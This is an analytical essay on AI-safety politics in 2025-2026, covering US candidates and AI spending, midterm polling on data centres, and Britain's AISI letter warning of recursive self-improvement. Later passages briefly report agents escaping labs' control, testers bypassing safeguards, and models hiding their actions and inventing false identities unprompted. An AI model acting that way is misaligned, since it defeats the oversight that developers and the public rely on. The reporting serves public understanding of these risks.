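Alex Bores, a computer scientist who sits in the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a 2025 bill that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan, which is so heavily Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary effectively decided the seat. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he also wanted compulsory independent tests and a possible kill switch in case AI development turned catastrophic.

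Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, entered the race against Bores in November 2025. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By June it had spent more on this race than on any other, and Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. Its advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for taking donations from Palantir's employees. The group apparently chose these criticisms because it doubted that Manhattan Democrats would turn against a candidate for wanting to regulate AI.

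Transformer's figures show that Bores also had rich friends:

| Who spent | On whose side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Micah Lasher, his main rival | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Anthropic indirectly funds | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
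| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people close to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies, giving directly | For Bores | More than $450,000 |

The committees with an interest in AI spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Including Bloomberg's money, the two sides spent about the same amount, though Bloomberg may not have been motivated by AI.

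Lasher, who was always the favourite, won by 39 per cent to about 35. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, wanted Lasher to succeed him. Governor Hochul had signed Bores's bill, but she endorsed Lasher because he had been her policy director.

It is unclear whether the attacks helped Bores. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May ranged from four points behind to ahead. But Lasher's chances on Kalshi also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, so traders may have just given up on the other candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, who came third with about 11 per cent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Much of the money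 supporting Bores also came late, and it could explain the May polls as well as the attacks can. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on political donations from people worried about AI, concludes that the fight raised Bores's profile "to little avail".

The industry got little for its money either. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. He had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres.

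Bores looks sincere if the test is whether he held his position when it could hurt him. He introduced his bill before Leading the Future existed, and he kept his position when the group attacked him. In April 2026 he proposed taxing the use of AI, and shares in the leading companies, to pay people whose jobs it displaced. But the attack made him nationally known, and Transformer credits the backlash with helping to bring in the $19 million. A calculating candidate could now see opposition from a rich group as an advantage.

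More candidates may campaign on AI risk. Leicht expects employees of the AI companies to have much more money to give once their firms sell shares to the public, and many of them are worried about AI. For now, he thinks the money mostly scares politicians away, because any race that receives it becomes a race about AI. He reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI. By his account, AI risk did not offer politicians an easy gain in the first half of 2026, even with $19 million available to a candidate who took it up.

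### Scott Wiener, who talked about housing

Scott Wiener was best known for housing laws when he introduced SB 1047 in the California senate in February 2024. Hardly any Americans then named AI as the country's most important problem. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, whom Wiener hoped to succeed in her San Francisco seat.

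After the governor vetoed the bill, Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which replaced the testing duties with milder ones. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) lists SB 53's main parts as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, disclosure of how developers manage safety risks, a system for reporting catastrophic incidents, and a public computing service for researchers. The governor signed SB 53 about three weeks before Wiener launched his campaign for Congress.

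Wiener barely advertised his work on AI risk in his run for Congress, though a politician who had taken up the issue to advance his career would surely have done so. In a launch statement reported in CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025), he boasted of more than 100 laws, with examples about mental health, housing, masked law enforcement officers and public transport. KTVU's *State Sen. Wiener officially announces he's running for Pelosi's seat in Congress* lists some of the priorities on his campaign site, including housing, health care and immigration, but not AI. He spent most of his launch video on Donald Trump.

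By the time he won, Wiener was giving AI slightly more prominence. In a post quoted in The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*, he promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence", after promises about the cost of living, wars and corruption. The article describes Israel as a central topic of the race. Both candidates in the general election were Democrats, since California's top two primary candidates advance whatever their party. Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor. With 57 per cent of the vote counted, Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, and Chan expected the gap to narrow.

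Pelosi opposed SB 1047, but the reasons she gave for endorsing Chan were Chan's record on health care, education and labour. Leading the Future did not attack Wiener in his June primary, although SB 1047 was a much tougher bill than the RAISE Act. Perhaps the committee, wanting to make an example of somebody, chose to target a candidate who was already likely to lose.

Wiener's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than Bores's, because he gained so little from it. He opposed the largest companies in his own city and a woman whose support he would soon need, lost, and tried again with a bill that could pass. He won a seat in Congress, but he would probably have been a strong candidate without mentioning AI.

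### Josh Hawley and the worried Republicans

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, took up the issue earlier than either of them. In May 2023 he was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal body to license advanced AI. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley also sponsored a bill to keep children away from AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners.

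Hawley won a second term in 2024 by nearly 14 points, in a state that Trump won by 18, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI as an issue. He does not face voters again until 2030. The issue suits him, because he has been fighting technology companies since he investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general in 2017. On the choice test, this mildly supports the theory, since he picked the framing that matched his existing reputation. His disagreement with a president of his own party who wanted fewer rules on AI counts against the theory, though the political risk is smaller for a senator with four years left. Commentators have long mentioned him as a possible presidential candidate, and any real benefit would probably come in a presidential run.

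Some Republicans have expressed fear of AI where it could win them few votes. An account posted by Rep. Min's office describes a low-profile gathering of lawmakers after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts there whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A reporter was evidently present, so the remark was not entirely private. One participant also asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms, which is compatible with fearing the technology.

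After the midterms, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined two Democrats in launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members, who plan to assess AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on the response. A caucus has little or no budget or legal power, so its members mainly gain contacts and attention.

### What voters were angry about

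By November AI was no longer a neglected issue, coming up in an estimated 40 per cent of congressional races, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. In September, Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked the Republican speaker to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. The request carried little political risk weeks before an election, since he was unlikely to agree, but the summer's break-ins had also given them a good reason to make it.

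NBC's exit poll is the main evidence on how much AI risk mattered to voters. In it, 23 per cent of voters called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor, but reports differ on what the question covered. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as covering AI and data centres together, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same percentages for data centres alone. The poll therefore doesn't separate voters afraid of extinction from voters with higher electricity bills.

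CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of more than half, this time for "AI data centers". This may not be independent confirmation, because NBC and CBS may have drawn on the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes a single poll of tens of thousands of voters that the firm SSRS ran for several news outlets.

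Voters can also call several issues major factors at once. CBS says that data centres were not the most crucial issue. CBS News (2026) found that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, while NBC's figure for AI and data centres was 23 per cent among all voters. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) also reports that economic issues concerned voters most. In Wisconsin, respondents to a Marquette poll taken before the election strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

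*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in Talking Points Memo, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. When people explained their views in their own words, the environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15, distrust of AI and its industry in 13, and utility bills in 10. The distrust answers come closest to concern about catastrophic risk, but they include people who simply dislike the companies. On election day voters approved nearly all of the 41 local measures against data centres, which concerned construction, power and land.

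Voters' concerns about AI and data centres overlap. CBS found that most voters think AI will do more harm than good, and that these voters oppose data centres near them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that people find it easier to vote against a building than a technology.

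Some campaigners seem to think that other harms persuade people more than catastrophic risk does. Leicht describes advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Lori Trahan over her draft bill with Jay Obernolte. The advertisements did not mention the bill's safety rules for the most powerful models. They linked the loss of state AI laws to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but the images still suggest what the group expected to persuade people. The group did not rely on catastrophic risk in its April letter to House appropriators either, which counts against the view that catastrophe is an easy sell.

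### Politicians who played down the danger

Dismissing AI risk attracted money and endorsements in 2024. Trump promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed him and gave millions of dollars to his side, citing AI policy as well as cryptocurrency and taxes. The same year, a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. In Transformer's view, Leading the Future was trying to defeat Bores in the same way.

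Two years later Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres a central part of his campaign. His opponent, Jon Husted, had voted for tax breaks for their developers, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the subject was an "anchor" around his neck. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". When public opinion turned, he announced a halt to new permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, repeatedly attacked him for changing his mind and beat him.

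Neither man lost for doubting that AI could end the world, and AI may not have caused either defeat. CBS called the election a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran, and Republicans were losing nearly everywhere. The August survey did find that opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so some people may have opposed them because they already opposed him.

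### The fight over an AI committee

Two weeks after the midterms, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Hickenlooper (2026) warned of a catastrophic incident in the short term, along with lost jobs, higher energy bills and water shortages, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election. He also proposed a select committee on AI, which he said would keep attention on the subject while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

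Politicians seldom put the expected gain in writing like this. The party's advantage was plainly part of the argument, but the warning could still be sincere. A senator who only wanted votes could have stopped at electricity bills, since banning self-improving AI is hardly a popular cause.

Van Hollen made AI a key part of his campaign for Senate Democratic leader (Popli, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, 2026). He promised basic safety legislation within 100 days, with compulsory independent evaluations of the leading developers (IBTimes UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, 2026). He also wanted a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. The issue evidently did not win Van Hollen the job, but the vote is weak evidence of how much AI mattered,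 because Schumer had been the favourite throughout and the ballot was secret.

Schumer's earlier work on AI had produced more promises of money than rules. In 2023 he held nine closed forums with executives and researchers, and the resulting plan recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the plan contained little about guardrails. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations on legislation.

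The proposed committee met resistance from current and incoming committee chairs. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who both expect to chair Senate committees in January, did not endorse Hickenlooper's idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until then, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

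Republicans had the same quarrel when they ran the House. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he wanted a select committee on AI but that existing committees feared it would "steal their jurisdiction away". Hakeem Jeffries, now in line to be speaker, avoided the problem that December when he set up a Democratic commission on AI, with the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees as co-chairs by virtue of their posts (Office of Rep. Lofgren, 2025). Sludge (2025), an investigative news site, complained that the commission's leaders were among the House Democrats closest to the technology industry. Despite these ties, one of those leaders, Josh Gottheimer, proposed compulsory NSA reviews of AI models less than a year later.

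The chairs have a reasonable case against a select committee. Their staff know banking, health or defence, all of which AI affects, while a select committee often can't write laws and might only hold hearings. But if the report about the House chairs is right, they were protecting their own authority, as an agency would. Their self-interest gave them a reason to oppose a new body whose whole purpose would be to draw attention to the danger of AI, and did not make them exaggerate that danger.

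## Andy Burnham's warning of November 2026

Andy Burnham set up a committee on AI with himself as chair while American senators were arguing over who should run one. He announced it on 30 November 2026, the day he told MPs that AI might soon advance beyond human control. This case comes closest to the arrangement critics describe, because an agency warned the politician who decides its budget, and he then published the warning.

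### How Burnham came to the subject

Burnham came late to the issue of AI. Shortly before he took office in July, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. He said he had needed persuading to give the minister for AI a cabinet seat, and a week after taking office he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train. Both details appear in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report.

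In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that companies racing to build self-improving AI were "gambling with our lives". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then called for an international treaty. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that he also offered Britain as an honest broker, said AI might help to cure cancer, and took as his model the small working groups that the G20 formed in the 2008 financial crisis. He had therefore chosen the subject two months before AISI's directors wrote to him.

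Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do, and he planned to call OpenAI's Sam Altman later. The directors dated their letter the next day. On the Monday, Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions the prime minister, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. His office said he had also asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon.

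Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet on 27 and 28 November 2027 in the city where he used to be mayor. It would rest on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
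- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and "bad actors" cannot get hold of it.

He did not propose to make any of this compulsory in Britain. He promised to pass a cyber security bill that would bring data centres under tougher rules and make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But he announced nothing that would let officials inspect a new AI model or delay its release. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, had argued that keeping Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules would be good policy and good politics. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there, because AI companies were unlikely to volunteer it.

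### What the letter claims

AI companies now use AI to build their next models. If models take over enough of the work, each generation could develop the next with little or no human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also told Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

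The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised the evidence in the letter. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, those agents would have cost about twice the researchers' pay in September, excluding shares. The directors thought progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027.

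They also described a danger that does not depend on full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and any errors they miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of this late, because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

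The directors wrote that they did not know when AI development would accelerate, or by how much. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data could slow it down, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own estimates.

### Does the evidence support the claim?

The letter claims that AI is speeding up its own development and that human oversight may not keep up. For the first claim it relies heavily on company figures, which are easy to misread. One of these figures, six days of agent work per researcher, measures activity, and agents can be busy without discovering anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said the company expected to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cautioned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall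 progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the company's figures on coding and experiments. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

The results since then are mixed. Eight days before the letter, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the work of running a trained model. In Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say the training of new models is increasingly automated, though humans still direct the experiments at OpenAI. Scribner adds that crossing the threshold would not be dangerous by itself.

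The people with the best view of this work therefore agree with AISI about the direction. They also have an interest in saying so, since investors like to hear that a company's product speeds up its own research. But the Associated Press reported that on the day of Burnham's hearing, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, which puts the company at a disadvantage against its competitors.

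AISI has better evidence of its own for the second claim. Its testers got past safeguards, and AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of agents during 2026. An earlier House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. The letter does not contradict that, because it is about what more capable systems could do.

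Campaigners went further than AISI. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that "experts agree" on the danger. By contrast, Higgins (2026) dismissed fears of AI escaping human control as unfounded in *Hyster-AI*, a newsletter article published two days after the hearing. He blamed "doomers" for the panic but conceded that recursive self-improvement was concerning on the face of it.

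On this evidence the letter is not threat inflation. Its main weakness is that it gives no probability. "Could" might mean a 1 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. The Cato Institute criticises people who name a real danger without saying how likely it is, and that criticism applies here, even though the directors called themselves "highly uncertain". They did name a year, so outsiders should be able to see by the end of 2027 whether progress has sped up.

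Burnham's version was a little stronger. He read the words "highly uncertain" to MPs and, as The Straits Times reported, said it was not "all doom". But he also told them "we're at the tipping point". His office left "highly uncertain" out of its press release and claimed that AI is advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is wrong, because METR had measured a doubling time of about four months in early 2025, so some people did expect it.

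AISI also published a new test result late on 1 December. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. The first time AISI used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours. Nobody was defending it, and AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

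If AISI is starting to please a sponsor who now pays for evidence of danger, its wording should become more alarming than its results justify. The wording of this blog post is more alarming than in April, when AISI stressed that it could not say how Claude Mythos Preview would do against a defended target. But the result is more alarming too, and one post is too little to judge by. The post is also about hacking, so it adds little to what is known about whether AI can improve itself.

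### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On the evening of Thursday 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, took online services down after a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department put 600 extra staff on its helplines.

Four days later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack using AI tools (Martin 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Later in the same answer he said "we are confirming" it. His office said only that the evidence "suggested" AI, and Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI had been used. Nobody named a suspect, the agency that made the assessment or the AI tools involved, and the government did not say whether AI had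 helped human hackers or carried out the attack by itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warned readers not to treat the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

An attack's speed is some evidence that AI was used. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though they still exploited old weaknesses. But criminals were automating attacks long before they had AI models, so an attack can be fast without AI. Burnham may well turn out to be right, but on 30 November he had grounds only to say "probably", and in one answer he claimed more than that.

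Calling the attack AI-enabled also helps the government explain why the attack succeeded, because a new and frightening technology makes a better explanation than old software. The budget models leave out this benefit. In January ministers had admitted that Whitehall's approach to its own cyber security had failed, and that they could not meet their target of protecting every government body from known flaws by 2030. There is no sign that Burnham used AI as an excuse, and he ordered a review of every department's defences.

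His figure for November's rise in AI-assisted attacks is also hard to interpret because it counts reports to the NCSC, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) notes that he gave no breakdown. Reports can rise because there are more attacks or because victims have learned to look for AI, and the NCSC had published guidance on such attacks that same month.

Whatever investigators find, the DWP attack provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement. People using AI to break into a pensions website is a different problem from AI that people cannot control, and a government could solve either one without solving the other. Burnham's office put both in one statement and cited the attack as proof of "why this matters". Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation include worst-case claims about unrelated questions, and the statement shows a trace of this.

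### What the agency and the prime minister stand to gain

The letter may help AISI keep its extra £120 million, but it cannot be the reason AISI got the money, because the Budget came a month earlier. Burnham would now find it awkward to cut the institute whose warning he read to Parliament, and his office mentioned the Budget's spending on AI testing and cyber defence in the same press release as the warning.

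AISI also gained work and standing. Burnham gave it the job of proposing international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and offered its expertise to other countries. It has a further interest in access to models. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* said in September that Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI. In the letter, the directors complained that companies keep their best models hidden, and promised draft standards on transparency. If companies follow those standards, AISI should see more of their models. That would benefit the institute, but anyone who thought the danger was real would also recommend it.

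The directors did not ask for legal powers in the letter, as far as the summaries show. In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI claimed that the government had already promised AISI a statutory footing, and wanted a regulator that would license the most advanced developers. Although they were writing to an alarmed prime minister, the directors offered voluntary standards instead. Niskanen's official would have asked for more, but Dunleavy's might not have, since licensing is the kind of routine work that his officials try to avoid.

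The main benefit to Burnham would probably be a reputation abroad. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to lead the G20, built much of his legacy on the response to the 2008 crisis, as enikos.gr notes. An unnamed person familiar with the discussions told Politico that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers.

Listeners may also count one warning several times when an agency and its sponsor warn together. The invented listener from earlier starts at 20 per cent, and a warning from a body with money at stake raises the estimate to about 28 per cent. If the companies, AISI and the prime minister each gave such a warning independently, the estimate should reach about 50 per cent. But Burnham was repeating AISI, and AISI took many of its figures from the companies, so the estimate should be nearer 28 per cent, plus whatever AISI's own tests add. Warnings from outsiders with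 less to gain should raise it more. The Bank of England, whose budget does not depend on fear of AI, had pointed to risks from the most advanced models the week before. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and could eventually check the figures at their source.

If the warning proves wrong, AISI probably has more to lose than Burnham. Its letter was careful, but people will remember the tipping point better than the caveats, and the institute can't control how a politician uses its work. It has served three prime ministers from two parties, partly because it looked like a research body. A future government that thinks Burnham exaggerated may blame AISI too.

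Burnham's bigger risk is an agreement that means nothing. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 official G20 documents on AI, none of which used the language of race or rivalry. The group adopted a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019 and has kept the same cooperative tone under every presidency since. Burnham should therefore find it fairly easy to get leaders to sign a Manchester Compact, but much harder to get independent experts into an American or Chinese company. Politico's sources said few people knew what form the compact would take. One senior figure already talked of an approach close to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that some in London do not expect everyone to join.

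### Bletchley and Manchester

Burnham joined a debate that was already loud, whereas few voters cared about the issue when Sunak took it up. He told the Liaison Committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July, and according to Politico some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark in WhatsApp groups. Because he came to the issue late, he can expect less of the credit that goes to whoever moves first. He also had more reason to act than Sunak, because MPs on his own side of the Commons opposed further delay. It is too early for polls to show whether the warning has helped him.

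Sunak and Burnham both heard the case from the same companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI grew out of Sunak's 2023 meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress "was surprising even to them". Burnham called two of the three men before his hearing and planned to call the third.

The evidence has changed much more than the people warning about AI. In 2023 the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for the institute as a precaution, to stop Britain from being "caught off guard" in a "highly uncertain" field. According to Eastern Eye, critics at the time thought it might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own testing. By 2026 AISI's tests had found models attempting cyberattacks, inventing false identities and hiding what they did, all without being told to. Sunak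 had to ask people to imagine most of this. AISI's directors still call themselves highly uncertain, but now about how fast things will get worse.

Burnham, however, has less international support than Sunak had. Sunak obtained American and Chinese signatures on a declaration within five months of announcing his summit. A group of heads of state did issue a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, and Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. But the United States stayed away from the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Burnham takes over the G20 presidency in Miami from Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.
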